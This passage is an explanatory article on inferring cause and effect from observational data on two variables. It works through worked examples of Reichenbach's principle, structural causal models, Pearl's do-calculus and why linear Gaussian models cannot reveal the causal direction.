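# Telling Cause from Effect with Two Variables: What Observational Data Can Reveal

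## What is the two-variable cause-effect problem?

The cause-effect problem is the task of deciding, from joint observations of two statistically dependent variables X and Y, whether X causes Y or Y causes X. It is the smallest case of causal discovery, a field of statistics and machine learning that aims to recover causal relations from non-experimental data. Since the early 2000s, researchers have proposed methods that find the causal direction if certain extra assumptions hold. Before then, researchers often assumed that they could never determine which variable was the cause from data on only two variables.

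The usual example is altitude and temperature. Mooij and Janzing (2008), in *Distinguishing between cause and effect*, paired the altitudes of 349 German weather stations, which range from 0 to 2,960 metres, with each station's mean temperature from 1961 to 1990. Higher stations are colder, by roughly one degree Celsius for every 100 metres. Altitude is clearly the cause, because raising a thermometer takes it into colder air, while heating or cooling a place does not change its altitude.

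Without column headings and units, the altitude data are just a list of 349 pairs of numbers. The two-variable cause-effect problem is to work out from such a list alone which column holds the cause. The altitude data are now part of the Max Planck Institute's *Database with cause-effect pairs*, which researchers call the Tübingen pairs and use as their standard benchmark.

The causal direction matters when someone wants to act. A correlation is equally useful for predicting either variable from the other, so a meteorologist can guess a station's altitude from its temperature, but heating the station would not lower its altitude. The surest way to find the direction is to change one variable in an experiment and record what happens to the other. Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, call controlled experiments the gold standard,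 but add that in many cases they would be too expensive, unethical or technically impossible. Sometimes the system that generated the data no longer exists. Some variables cannot be manipulated at all. For example, another of Mooij and Janzing's data sets gives the age and length of abalone, a kind of sea snail, and an experimenter cannot change a snail's age except by waiting.

### Joint, marginal and conditional distributions

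A toy example with two variables that take only the values 0 and 1 is enough to introduce the probabilities involved. Let X be 1 with probability 0.3. Let Y copy X, except that with probability 0.1 the copy flips to the other value. The four possible outcomes then have these probabilities:

| | Y = 1 | Y = 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X = 1** | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| **X = 0** | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
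| **Total** | 0.34 | 0.66 | 1.00 |

The four inner cells give the joint distribution, P(X,Y). For instance, the top left cell is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, the chance that X is 1 and the copy does not flip. The totals at the edges give the marginal distributions, P(X) and P(Y), which describe each variable on its own.

A conditional distribution describes one variable among the cases where the other has a particular value. Each of its probabilities is a cell divided by its row or column total. Among the cases with X = 1, the probability that Y = 1 is 0.27 / 0.30 = 0.9, and among the cases with X = 0 it is 0.07 / 0.70 = 0.1. Using the column totals instead, the probability that X = 1 is 0.27 / 0.34, about 0.79, among the cases with Y = 1, and 0.03 / 0.66, about 0.05, among the cases with Y = 0.

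X and Y would be independent if every cell equalled the product of its row total and its column total. The top left cell is 0.27, far above its product of 0.30 × 0.34 = 0.102, so the variables are dependent. In the recipe that produced the table, the row conditionals (0.9 and 0.1) describe the mechanism, the process that produces the effect from the cause. The column conditionals are just as easy to compute from the table, but they don't describe any process.

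### Where a dependence can come from

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach tied dependence to causation in *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956. Under his common cause principle, if two events A and B are positively correlated, then either A causes B, B causes A, or an earlier event C causes both. In the last case, C must account for the whole correlation, so A and B are independent given that C happens and also given that it does not. Reichenbach described this by saying that C "screens off" A from B.

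Reichenbach's own illustration was a travelling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they sometimes share tainted food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives example probabilities. The food is tainted with probability 0.1. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 if the food is tainted and 0.1 if it is not, in either case independently of the other. Each is then ill on 17% of nights, so if their illnesses were unrelated, both would be ill on 0.17 × 0.17, or about 2.9% of nights. They are actually both ill on 0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 7.3% of nights, and the shared food accounts for the whole excess.

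A common cause is called a confounder when it makes two variables correlate and someone might mistake them for cause and effect. Robert Matthews, then at Aston University, looked for an example in real data that was absurd but not trivially easy to explain away. As Priceonomics recounts, he compared the number of storks with the number of human births in European countries and found a correlation of 0.62. If the two numbers were unrelated, a correlation at least that strong would turn up only once in 125 tries. The likely confounder is land area, since a large country has room for more storks and more people, and the births were totals rather than rates per head. The significance test made chance an unlikely explanation for the correlation, but it could not show whether storks cause births.

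Reichenbach's three options leave out two possibilities. One is feedback, in which X and Y cause each other. In an example from Mooij and colleagues, a warmer planet has less sea ice, and because ice reflects sunlight, having less of it makes the planet warmer.

The other possibility is selection on a common effect, or selection bias, where the dependence comes from how someone gathered the data. Mooij and colleagues illustrate it with cars. An empty battery and a broken starter motor are presumably independent across all cars, but a mechanic sees only cars that will not start. Suppose each fault occurs in one car in ten and a car fails to start exactly when it has at least one of them. Then 19% of cars fail to start, and about 53% of those have a broken starter (0.10 / 0.19). If the mechanic finds that the battery is fine, the starter must be broken. If the battery is empty, the chance of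 a broken starter falls back to 10%. The two faults are therefore strongly dependent in the mechanic's records, although neither causes the other and they share no cause.

Some sample correlations have no causal source. Sober (2001) pointed out in *Venetian sea levels, british bread prices* that both quantities have risen over the centuries, so bread in Britain tends to be expensive in years when the water in Venice is high. Sober took this as a counterexample to Reichenbach's principle. The usual defence, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that successive years are not independent draws from one stable distribution, so the sample correlation does not reflect a dependence between probabilities. But in Reichenbach's own example, illness in a theatre troupe also carries over from one day to the next, so a strict enough rule about independent draws would exclude that example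 too.

### The structural causal model

To say that X causes Y, in the sense the field uses, is to say that forcing X to take a different value from outside would change the distribution of Y. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this operation do(x). A joint distribution has no place for it, because it records only what happens when everyone leaves the system alone. A structural causal model does have a place for it. For two variables where X is the cause, the model consists of two assignments:

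X := N_X

Y := f(X, N_Y), with N_X and N_Y independent of each other

The sign := assigns the value of the right-hand side to the left-hand side, as in a computer program, so the line can't be rearranged like an algebraic equation. The noise terms N_X and N_Y stand for everything outside the model, and N_Y combines all the causes of Y other than X. f can be any function. In older structural equation models, popular in economics, sociology and psychology, f is linear and the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped). Mooij and colleagues describe these assumptions as mathematically convenient but not always realistic.

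The toy table fits this form. N_X is 1 with probability 0.3, N_Y is 1 with probability 0.1, and f returns X when N_Y is 0 and 1 − X when N_Y is 1. A program that runs these two lines 1,000 times will produce about 300 cases with X = 1 and about 700 with X = 0. Y will differ from X in about 30 of the first group and about 70 of the second. Dividing the four counts by 1,000 gives approximately the probabilities in the table.

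The model requires the noise in Y, N_Y, to be independent of X. If N_Y included land area, and land area also influenced X, then N_Y and X would be dependent and the model would be wrong. Selection and feedback also break the independence. The short form of the model is therefore justified only after confounding, selection and feedback have been ruled out.

### The simplified problem

Most work on two variables starts by ruling out other explanations for their dependence. Mooij and colleagues assume that X and Y are dependent, with no common cause, no selection on a common effect, and no feedback. They also assume that the observations are independent draws from one joint distribution. Under these assumptions, either X causes Y or Y causes X. The direction is identifiable if the joint distribution and the assumptions together determine which is right.

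These are strong assumptions, and even the altitude data do not meet them exactly. Mooij and Janzing acknowledge that latitude may be a confounder, because Germany's mountains are all in the south, far from the sea, and both latitude and distance from the sea affect the climate. They argue that this confounder should push the correlation the other way. The warmest places in the data are low but far south, in the Upper Rhine Valley, so latitude alone should make temperature rise with altitude, but in the data it clearly falls. They conclude that the direct effect dominates. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on knowledge of German geography, which cannot be read from two unlabelled columns of data. Selection could also be a problem, because Mooij and Janzing kept only stations with no missing data. If cold, remote summits lost more readings than other places, the remaining stations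 would be a sample selected on an effect of both variables.

The assumption of independent draws separates the problem from the study of time series, where the order of events offers clues about causes, as Brogueira and Figueiredo (2026) note in *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL*. Shuffling the list of weather stations loses no information. But Brogueira and Figueiredo (2025), in *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability*, question the assumption, arguing that the order of the data can be irrelevant even when the draws are not independent. In their example, a hidden coin toss picks one of two urns with different shares of black balls, and every draw comes from that urn, with each ball going back before the next draw. If the shares are 90% and 10%, the first ball is black with probability 0.5, but after one black ball the next is black with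 probability 0.82, because the first draw was evidence about which urn is in use. Statisticians call such a sequence exchangeable. Brogueira and Figueiredo think that real cause-effect data are mostly exchangeable, with uncertainty about the mechanism taking the place of uncertainty about the urn.

Readers who know causal inference from medicine or economics may be used to the opposite problem, in which the causal direction is often known and the main concern is confounding. In epidemiology, for example, the direction is often clear because a patient takes a drug before recovering or failing to recover, but doctors may have given the drug to patients who were less ill to begin with. Researchers want to know the average treatment effect, which is the average difference between each patient's outcome with the drug and without it. They can observe only one of these outcomes for each patient,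 so they randomise when they can. In the two-variable problem, researchers assume there is no confounding and try to infer the direction. Mooij and colleagues state that a method that can distinguish "X causes Y" from "Y causes X" cannot necessarily distinguish either from a hidden common cause, so its result would not rule out land area as the explanation in the stork example.

### Why conditional independence gives no answer here

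An older and larger branch of causal discovery works with three or more variables. Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019) survey three decades of this work in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*. They include constraint-based methods, which test which variables become independent once others are held fixed and keep only the causal graphs that fit the results.

The car example shows how such a method can find a direction. Suppose the data record theTRUE condition of each car's battery and starter, and whether the car starts. The battery and the starter are independent overall but dependent among cars that fail to start. When two variables are each statistically dependent on a third, this pattern arises if both of them cause it. If the third variable were instead their common cause, or a link in a chain between them, the two would be dependent overall and independent once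 the third is fixed. So the method can draw arrows from the battery and the starter to "starts", provided that no hidden common cause interferes and that the independences in the data reflect the causal structure rather than an exact cancellation of effects. The second condition is called faithfulness.

Even three variables are not always enough to identify the causal structure. In the theatre troupe, the two illnesses are dependent overall but independent once the state of the food is fixed. Tainted food that sickens both actors would produce this pattern, but so would a chain in which the leading lady's illness contaminates the food, which then sickens the leading man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* explains that an event can meet Reichenbach's conditions without being a common cause.

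With only two variables, X and Y, there is no third variable to condition on, so the only independence to test is between X and Y. The problem assumes that they are dependent, and they would be dependent whether X causes Y or Y causes X. The two graphs therefore belong to the same Markov equivalence class, the set of causal graphs that imply the same conditional independences, and more data would not change that. Evidence about direction has to come from a feature of the joint distribution other than conditional independence, together with an assumption that connects this feature to causation. Erosheva (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Bivariate Functional Causal Discovery*, reviews the methods that model the effect as a function of the cause. The review finds that these methods depend on such structural and distributional assumptions and typically come without statistical inference,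 so users get a causal direction but usually no measure of how far to trust it.

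## How does Pearl define causation, and what does the do-calculus add?

With only observational data, "X causes Y" and "Y causes X" belong to the same Markov equivalence class. An experiment would distinguish them, and Pearl's definition of causation specifies what the experiment would have to show. People often confuse the do-operator, which supplies this definition, with the do-calculus, a set of three inference rules for calculating the result of an experiment from observational data. Only someone who already knows the causal graph can use the do-calculus.

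### Intervention as a replaced equation

Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, defines do(x) as an operation on a structural causal model that replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The interventional distribution P(Y given do(x)) is the distribution of Y in the altered model. Mooij and colleagues define X as a cause of Y if P(Y given do(x)) differs from P(Y given do(x′)) for some values x and x′.

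In the toy example, where Y copies X with a 10% error rate, setting X to 1 turns the two assignments into:

X := 1

Y := f(X, N_Y)

Y still copies X with the same error rate, so P(Y = 1 given do(X = 1)) = 0.9. Setting X to 0 gives P(Y = 1 given do(X = 0)) = 0.1. The two probabilities differ, so X causes Y. Setting Y to 1 instead gives:

X := N_X

Y := 1

The line for X is the same as before, so P(X = 1 given do(Y = 1)) is still 0.3. Setting Y to 0 also gives 0.3, so Y does not cause X. In the undisturbed data, P(X = 1 given Y = 1) is about 0.79. Y normally copies X, so seeing Y = 1 is good evidence that X = 1, but Y's value is no evidence about X when an experimenter has set it.

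Experiments on both variables would make the cause-effect problem easy to solve. If X causes Y but Y does not cause X, setting X changes the distribution of Y, but setting Y does not change the distribution of X. If each variable causes the other, both distributions change. If a hidden common cause explains the whole dependence, neither distribution changes.

The idea of replacing an equation is older than Pearl's notation. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) traces it to econometrics in the 1940s and notes that Strotz and Wold called it "wiping out" in 1960. Pearl at first wrote set(X = x) instead of do(x). He argued in *A Causal Calculus for Statistical Research* (1995) that many statisticians avoided causal problems because they had no notation to distinguish causal influence from association.

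In the toy example, P(Y = 1 given X = 1) is also 0.9, so seeing X and setting X lead to the same prediction about Y. A confounder can make the two predictions differ, even on whether a treatment helps. Bareinboim and colleagues constructed a medical example in which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Of these resistant patients, 95% have hypertension, and no other patients do. Doctors give a drug to 90% of patients with hypertension and 10% of the others. All resistant patients survive with the drug, and 70% survive without it. All other patients die with the drug, but 30% survive without it.

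In the records, 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. But if everyone took it, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. The drug looks helpful because doctors gave it mostly to resistant patients, who were more likely to survive anyway.

### The three rules of the do-calculus

Often nobody can run the experiment, but there are observational data and a causal graph, in which each variable has an arrow from each of its direct causes. The do-calculus is a way of rewriting an expression that contains "do" as one that doesn't, so that observational data are enough to calculate it.

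Each rule applies only if certain variables are independent, which we can check in the graph with a test called d-separation. The test applies the patterns from the theatre and car examples to whole paths. Holding fixed a common cause or a link in a chain blocks a path. A common effect also blocks a path, unless we hold fixed that effect or one of its own effects. Two variables are independent if every path between them is blocked.

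In the table, X, Y, Z and W are separate sets of variables, and X and W may be empty. A rule applies if Y and Z are independent given X and W in the graph that remains after the deletions listed in the last column.

| Rule | Equation | Arrows to delete before the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Insert or delete an observation | P(y given do(x), z, w) = P(y given do(x), w) | All arrows into X |
| 2. Exchange an action and an observation | P(y given do(x), do(z), w) = P(y given do(x), z, w) | All arrows into X and all arrows out of Z |
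| 3. Insert or delete an action | P(y given do(x), do(z), w) = P(y given do(x), w) | All arrows into X, then all arrows into members of Z that are not ancestors of anything in W |

Rule 1 is the ordinary test for whether an observation is irrelevant, applied after someone has set X. Setting X removes the arrows into it, because X no longer depends on its usual causes.

Rule 2 covers the cases where observing Z is as good as setting it. Once the arrows out of Z are removed, any remaining dependence between Z and Y must come from something other than Z's effect on Y, such as a common cause. If no dependence remains, Y has the same distribution whether Z took its value naturally or an experimenter set it.

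Rule 3 covers actions that have no effect. The test removes the arrows into Z, so that Z can be connected to Y only through what Z influences. If there is no such connection, setting Z does not affect Y. The arrows into Z have to stay, however, if Z influences an observed variable in W. That variable is then evidence about the natural value of Z, and so about the causes of Z, which may also affect Y. Setting Z destroys this evidence.

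For the graph X → Y, the rules reproduce the results of the toy example. Deleting the arrow out of X leaves the two variables unconnected, so by rule 2, P(Y given do(x)) = P(Y given x), which is 0.9 when both values are 1. Deleting the arrow into Y also leaves them unconnected, so by rule 3, P(X given do(y)) = P(X), which is 0.3 for X = 1.

Someone who drew the arrow from Y to X and applied the same rules to the same table would conclude that P(Y = 1 given do(X = 1)) is 0.34, the overall frequency of Y = 1, and that P(X = 1 given do(Y = 1)) is 0.79. They could not detect the mistake from the data, because a model in which Y causes X can produce the same table. The do-calculus takes the direction of the arrow as an input, so it cannot determine which of two variables is the cause.

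### Adjusting for a confounder

The rules are more useful when there are more variables. In the medical example, resistance is a confounder: it affects survival directly, and it affects who takes the drug through hypertension. Suppose nobody has measured resistance, but the doctors have recorded hypertension. Let X be the drug, Y survival and Z hypertension. Averaging over the values of Z gives:

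P(y given do(x)) = Σ_z P(y given do(x), z) × P(z given do(x))

The first step is to delete the arrow into X. The only path left between X and Z runs through survival, a common effect that is not held fixed, so X and Z are independent. Rule 3 therefore lets us replace P(z given do(x)) with P(z). This means giving patients the drug does not change whether they had hypertension beforehand.

Now restore that arrow and delete the arrow out of X. The only path left between X and Y runs through Z, and holding Z fixed blocks it. By rule 2 one can replace P(y given do(x), z) with P(y given x, z). The result no longer contains "do":

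P(y given do(x)) = Σ_z P(y given x, z) × P(z)

This formula is the back-door adjustment. Its name comes from the paths that it deals with, which start with an arrow into X rather than out of it. For the medical example it gives:

| | Share of all patients | Survival with the drug | Survival without the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hypertension** | 23.75% | 100% | 70% |
| **No hypertension** | 76.25% | 1.6% | 30.7% |
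| **Weighted average** | | 25% | 40% |

The weighted averages match the results of the imagined experiment, even though nobody measured resistance. The raw comparison was wrong because it weighted the rows differently for the two groups. About 74% of the patients who took the drug had hypertension, compared with about 3% of those who did not take it.

More generally, the adjustment works for any set of variables Z that contains no effect of X and blocks every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X. Both conditions depend on the graph. If hypertension were a side effect of the drug, rule 3 would not apply, and the formula could give a wrong answer with no sign of the error in the data.

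Some effects are identifiable even though no such set exists. Suppose a hidden confounder affects X and Y, but X influences Y only through a measured variable Z, which the confounder does not affect. The rules then lead to the front-door adjustment:

P(y given do(x)) = Σ_z P(z given x) × Σ_x′ P(y given x′, z) × P(x′)

The first factor is the effect of X on Z, which has no confounder. The inner sum is the effect of Z on Y, adjusted for X.

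### Completeness

Pearl proved in 1995 that the three rules are sound, meaning that they give correct results if the graph is correct, and conjectured that no further rules were needed. Two pairs of researchers confirmed this independently in 2006. Huang and Valtorta, in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*, used the rules to derive the steps of an algorithm that they had already shown to find every identifiable effect. They also showed that rule 1 is redundant, because applying rule 2 and then rule 3 gives the same result. Shpitser and Pearl, in *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions*, extended their own completeness proof to conditional effects of the form P(y given do(x), z).

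Completeness means that if the graph and the observational distribution together determine a causal effect, some sequence of the rules and ordinary probability steps will express it without "do". If no sequence works, at least two models share the graph and the observational distribution but give different values for the effect, so no statistical method can determine it without further assumptions.

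Bareinboim and colleagues give such a pair of models for just two variables. In each model, X causes Y, and a hidden fair coin affects both variables. X copies the coin. In the first model, Y also becomes 1 whenever X differs from the coin. X never differs from the coin in observational data, so the two models produce identical data. When an experimenter sets X, it can differ from the coin, so P(Y = 1 given do(X = 1)) is 5/8 in the first model but 1/4 in the second. Knowing that X causes Y is therefore not enough to find the size of the effect from observational data if there may be a hidden confounder.

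The completeness results cover particular kinds of input. Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026), in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, gave what they believe is the first general formal definition of completeness and confirmed the earlier results under it. But they showed that the rules are incomplete when the input can be any collection of distributions. In their counterexample, the graph is known, along with three joint distributions that each cover two of the four observed variables. Together these determine the joint distribution of another pair, but it cannot be derived using the rules, even though it involves no intervention.

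### Pearl's three levels

Pearl sorts questions about a system into three levels, called the ladder of causation. The first level is association, or seeing, which includes questions such as what a doctor can learn about a disease from a symptom. Conditional probabilities answer such questions, and Bareinboim and colleagues place supervised machine learning at this level. The second level is intervention, or doing, which includes questions such as whether my headache will go away if I take an aspirin. The third is counterfactual, or imagining, which includes questions such as whether a headache that went away after I took an aspirin would have gone away without it.

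A counterfactual question asks what would have happened otherwise, given what actually happened. In the medical example, only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have survived with the drug, while about 89% of those who survived would have died with it. Withholding the drug from these patients was therefore mostly the right decision, and giving it to everyone would be very harmful. No experiment could measure these percentages directly, because nobody can go back and treat a patient who has already died. Bareinboim and colleagues calculated them from the full set of equations.

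A simpler example shows why experiments are not always enough. Suppose half of all patients recover, whether or not they receive a treatment, and a randomised trial confirms this. In one model, the treatment does nothing. In another, it reverses every patient's outcome, so those who would have recovered without it die, and those who would have died recover. Both models produce the same observational data and trial results. Now take a patient who received the treatment and died. Without it, the patient would still have died in the first model but would have survived in the second.

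This example also shows a limit of the interventional definition of causation. In the second model, the treatment determines whether each patient lives, but setting it does not change the distribution of outcomes, so the treatment does not cause the outcome by the definition that Mooij and colleagues use. That definition is about populations, so it misses individual effects that cancel exactly.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

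Bareinboim, Correa, Ibeling and Icard proved that, for almost every structural causal model, complete knowledge of one of the three levels leaves some questions at higher levels unanswered. Complete knowledge means knowing the exact distributions, so collecting more data of the same kind would not help.

"Almost" here means that the exceptions have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth probability distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception. Exceptions do exist. For example, if X is a fair coin and Y equals X without noise, experiments determine the answer to every counterfactual question.

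The "almost" is needed only for the gap between intervention and counterfactuals. The gap between association and intervention has no exceptions, because for every model there is another with the same observational distribution but different effects of interventions. When the variables are dependent, one can build the second model by attributing all the dependence to a hidden common cause. For the toy table, suppose a hidden random draw selects one of the four cells with the right probability, and X and Y both take their values from that cell. The table stays the same, but setting X no longer affects Y.

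The theorem assumes a finite number of variables, each with finitely many values, and no causal cycles. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) proved a related result using topology instead of measure. They showed that causal inference without substantive assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of models, meaning one that is negligibly small in the topological sense. Both results describe the space of possible models and don't show how often the exceptional ones occur in nature.

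Bareinboim and colleagues stress that their theorem does not rule out causal inference from observational data, because assumptions about the model can supply what the data lack. The do-calculus assumes a causal graph, which lets it answer some causal questions from observational data, but in the cause-effect problem the graph is unknown.

### Is the definition circular?

An action that sets X in the real world may also change other things. For example, a hospital might move the patients who receive a drug to a better ward, which could also affect their survival. To count as an intervention on the drug alone, the action must affect survival only through the drug. But "affect" and "through" are causal terms, so defining causation by intervention seems to presuppose causation.

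The philosopher James Woodward accepts that the definition uses causal notions but denies that this defeats its purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that older philosophical theories tried to reduce causation to something non-causal, such as free human action, and that critics found the reduction unconvincing. Statisticians who linked causation to manipulation mostly wanted instead to clarify what causal claims mean and how they connect to one another. According to an earlier version of the entry, the interventionist account treats an intervention as a suitable causal process from outside the system, which need not involve a human.

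The circularity is also less damaging than it first appears, because the causal knowledge an experiment requires is different from the causal knowledge it produces. To justify assigning a drug by coin toss, a researcher must know that the toss decides who takes the drug and does not affect survival in any other way, but does not need to know whether the drug works.

Pearl starts with the equations and defines do(x) by deleting one of them. This definition does not mention actions, so it is not circular, but it takes the causal meaning of the equations for granted. It also lets Pearl apply do(x) to variables that nobody can manipulate. Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman have argued that the effect of obesity on mortality is not well defined unless researchers specify an intervention, since different ways of changing body mass index may have different effects on mortality. Pearl disputes this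 in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*. His later reply, *On the Interpretation of do(x)* (2019), lists three uses for the effect of a variable that nobody can set. Such an effect is a theoretical limit on what future interventions could achieve, constrains the effects of variables that people can already manipulate, and can be a step in calculating those effects.

These replies work well when everyone agrees on the mechanisms, but are less helpful for abstract variables. In *Phenomenological Causality*, Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022) ask which of the many policies that influence gross national product should count as interventions on it rather than on employment or something else. Checking which variables each policy affects directly would require the causal graph that the interventions were supposed to define.

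They propose starting with a set of elementary actions, such as those that are simple to carry out. X causes Y if each of these actions changes either P(X) or P(Y given X), but not both. In their example, a child places a ball somewhere on a sloped track, and sensors measure its speed further down. An older child may start the ball from higher up, which changes the distribution of starting positions but not the relation between position and speed. Moving the sensors changes that relation but not the starting positions. To change the distribution of speeds without changing P(position given speed), someone would have to change the starting positions, move the sensors, and match the two changes carefully. By this definition, position causes speed.

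The toy table shows why the direction is usually unambiguous. Suppose an action raises P(X = 1) from 0.3 to 0.5 and leaves the copying mechanism alone. P(Y = 1) then rises from 0.34 to 0.5, and P(X = 1 given Y = 1) rises from 0.79 to 0.9. If Y were the cause, the action would have changed both the cause's distribution and the mechanism, so it could not be elementary. Janzing and Garrido Mejia prove that this always happens if X and Y have the same number of possible values and the joint table has no zeros and has full rank, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others.

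The drawback of the proposal is that the causal direction depends on which actions count as elementary. In another example, a player has an urn of red and blue balls and may swap a ball of one color for one of the other, or add or remove red balls. The number of blue balls changes only through a swap, which also changes the number of red balls by the same amount in the opposite direction. Adding or removing red balls doesn't change the number of blue balls. The number of blue balls is therefore the cause and the number of red balls the effect. If the player could add or remove blue balls instead of red ones, the direction would be reversed.

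Under this definition, the principle of independent mechanisms is part of what causation means. But applying the definition requires comparing distributions before and after an action, which is impossible with a single joint distribution. Inferring the causal direction from one joint distribution therefore requires the further assumption that the independence of the mechanisms leaves a detectable trace in it.

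## Why can the joint distribution alone not settle the direction?

Any joint distribution of two variables can come from either a model in which X causes Y or one in which Y causes X. In the original model behind the toy table, X is 1 with probability 0.3, and Y copies X with a 10% error rate. A model in which Y causes X produces the same table if Y is 1 with probability 0.34, and X is then 1 with probability 0.794 when Y is 1 and 0.045 when Y is 0. Both variables are 1 with probability 0.34 × 0.794 = 0.27, as before. The other three cells also match after rounding: 0.34 × 0.206 = 0.07, 0.66 × 0.045 = 0.03, and 0.66 × 0.955 = 0.63.

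Someone with a million draws from one of these recipes could not tell which recipe it was. An experiment would settle the matter quickly, because the two recipes give different answers to every question about an intervention:

| | Original recipe (X causes Y) | Reversed recipe (Y causes X) |
|---|---|---|
| P(Y = 1 given do(X = 1)) | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| P(Y = 1 given do(X = 0)) | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| P(X = 1 given do(Y = 1)) | 0.30 | 0.79 |
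| P(X = 1 given do(Y = 0)) | 0.30 | 0.05 |

### A structural model in each direction

Mooij and colleagues show how to construct a structural causal model, with noise independent of the cause, for any two numerical variables whose joint distribution has a positive density. The construction uses the conditional cumulative distribution function F(y given x), which is the probability that Y is at most y among the cases with X = x. It has three steps:

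1. For each case, calculate E = F(Y given X). This is the case's rank, on a scale from 0 to 1, among all cases with the same X. For example, a weather station that is warmer than 70% of the stations at its altitude has a rank of 0.7.
2. Use E as the noise. At any altitude, 10% of stations have a rank below 0.1, 20% have a rank below 0.2, and so on. E therefore has the same uniform distribution whatever X is, which means that E and X are independent.
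3. Invert F to get back to Y. A station's altitude and its rank together determine its temperature, so Y = F⁻¹(E given X).

The resulting model draws X from P(X), draws E uniformly between 0 and 1, and sets Y := F⁻¹(E given X). It reproduces the joint distribution exactly, but none of the steps depends on which variable is the cause. If we instead rank each station's altitude among stations with the same temperature, the same steps produce a model in which temperature causes altitude, and it fits the data equally well.

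Many cases in the toy table are tied, so we can't calculate a rank for each one. To run the reversed recipe, we instead draw E uniformly at random between 0 and 1, independently of Y. We then set X to 1 if E is above a threshold, which is 0.206 when Y = 1 and 0.955 when Y = 0. Otherwise, we set X to 0.

If X is the cause and there is no confounding, the forward model also correctly predicts the effects of interventions, however many unobserved causes the noise term stands for. Mooij and colleagues call such a model interventionally equivalent to the true process. The backward model is in general only observationally equivalent, meaning that it generates the same data but predicts different effects for interventions.

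### Markov equivalence with two variables

The causal graph in which X causes Y implies that P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y given x), and the graph in which Y causes X implies that P(x, y) = P(y) × P(x given y). Both equations are the product rule of probability, which holds for every joint distribution, so neither graph rules out any joint distribution. The graph with no arrow implies that P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y), which is false whenever the variables are dependent.

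Two variables have three possible acyclic graphs, which fall into two Markov equivalence classes. One class contains only the graph with no arrow. The other contains both graphs with an arrow, so independence tests cannot tell those two apart.

Without further restrictions, the forward and backward models fit the toy table equally well, so comparing their fit can't settle the direction either. Each model also has three free parameters: 0.3, 0.9 and 0.1 forwards, and 0.34, 0.794 and 0.045 backwards. A criterion that penalises extra parameters therefore gives a tie.

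### The linear Gaussian case

Allowing only simple functions does not always reveal the direction, even though it may rule out the backward function from the ranking construction, which may be very complicated. It fails in the most familiar case, where the function is linear and all the variables are Gaussian.

Suppose Y = X + E, where X and E are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Y then has variance 2, and its covariance with X is 1, so the best linear prediction of X from Y is 0.5Y. Call the prediction error E′:

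E′ = X − 0.5Y = 0.5X − 0.5E

E′ has variance 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and its covariance with Y is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Two jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so E′ is independent of Y. The equation X = 0.5Y + E′ is therefore a linear Gaussian model in the backward direction, and it produces the same joint distribution as the forward model. If we set Y to 2, the mean of X stays at 0 in the forward model but becomes 1 in the backward model.

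A backward model also exists when the variances are unequal. For any forward model Y = αX + E with independent Gaussian X and E, Mooij and colleagues give the backward slope as α Var(X) / (α² Var(X) + Var(E)). The backward noise is independent of Y, just as E is independent of X.

This result depends on the Gaussian shape. Suppose instead that X and E are coin tosses, each equal to 1 or −1 with probability one half. The variances are still 1, so the backward slope is still 0.5 and E′ still has zero covariance with Y. But E′ now depends on Y. It is 0 when Y is 2 or −2, and 1 or −1 when Y is 0, so no linear model with independent noise fits in the backward direction. *Discovery of non-gaussian linear causal models using ICA* (2012) credits Shimizu and Kano with first showing, in 2003, that non-Gaussian noise can reveal the causal direction in linear models. The paper extends the idea to more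 variables and calls the model LiNGAM (linear, non-Gaussian, acyclic model).

### Assumptions that break the symmetry

Any method that infers a direction from the joint distribution must therefore add an assumption that excludes most backward models. This assumption cannot come from the data, and a different assumption may reverse the inferred direction.

Mooij and colleagues cite a proof by Peters and Bühlmann that the direction of a linear Gaussian model is identifiable if all its noise terms have equal variances, counting the cause itself as a noise term. In the Gaussian example, both variances are 1 in the forward model, but they are 2 and 0.5 in the backward model, so under this assumption X is the cause. Measuring Y in units twice as large halves every value of Y. The forward variances become 1 and 0.25, and the backward variances both become 0.5, so the same assumption now implies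 that Y is the cause. A change of units can't change what causes what, so the assumption is only reasonable if there is some reason to expect equal variances in the units used.

For the toy table, one could assume that copying errors are equally likely for both values of the cause. In the forward direction, the error rate is always 10%. In the backward direction, it is about 21% when Y = 1 and 5% when Y = 0, so under this assumption X must be the cause. But if X were a fair coin, the error rate would be 10% in both directions, and the assumption would not settle the direction. If someone had generated the table with the reversed recipe, the method would give the wrong answer.

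Eberhardt (2016), in *Introduction to the foundations of causal discovery*, organises the methods of the field by the assumptions they depend on. For two variables, the main assumptions fall into four groups:

| Group | Assumption | Toy example |
|---|---|---|
| **Restricted functions** | The effect is a simple function of the cause and the noise, for example a function of the cause plus independent noise. | The error rate is constant only in the forward direction. |
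| **Restricted complexity** | P(cause) and P(effect given cause) are simpler in total than the two distributions for the reverse direction. | The forward recipe needs two numbers, 0.3 and 0.1. The backward recipe needs three. |
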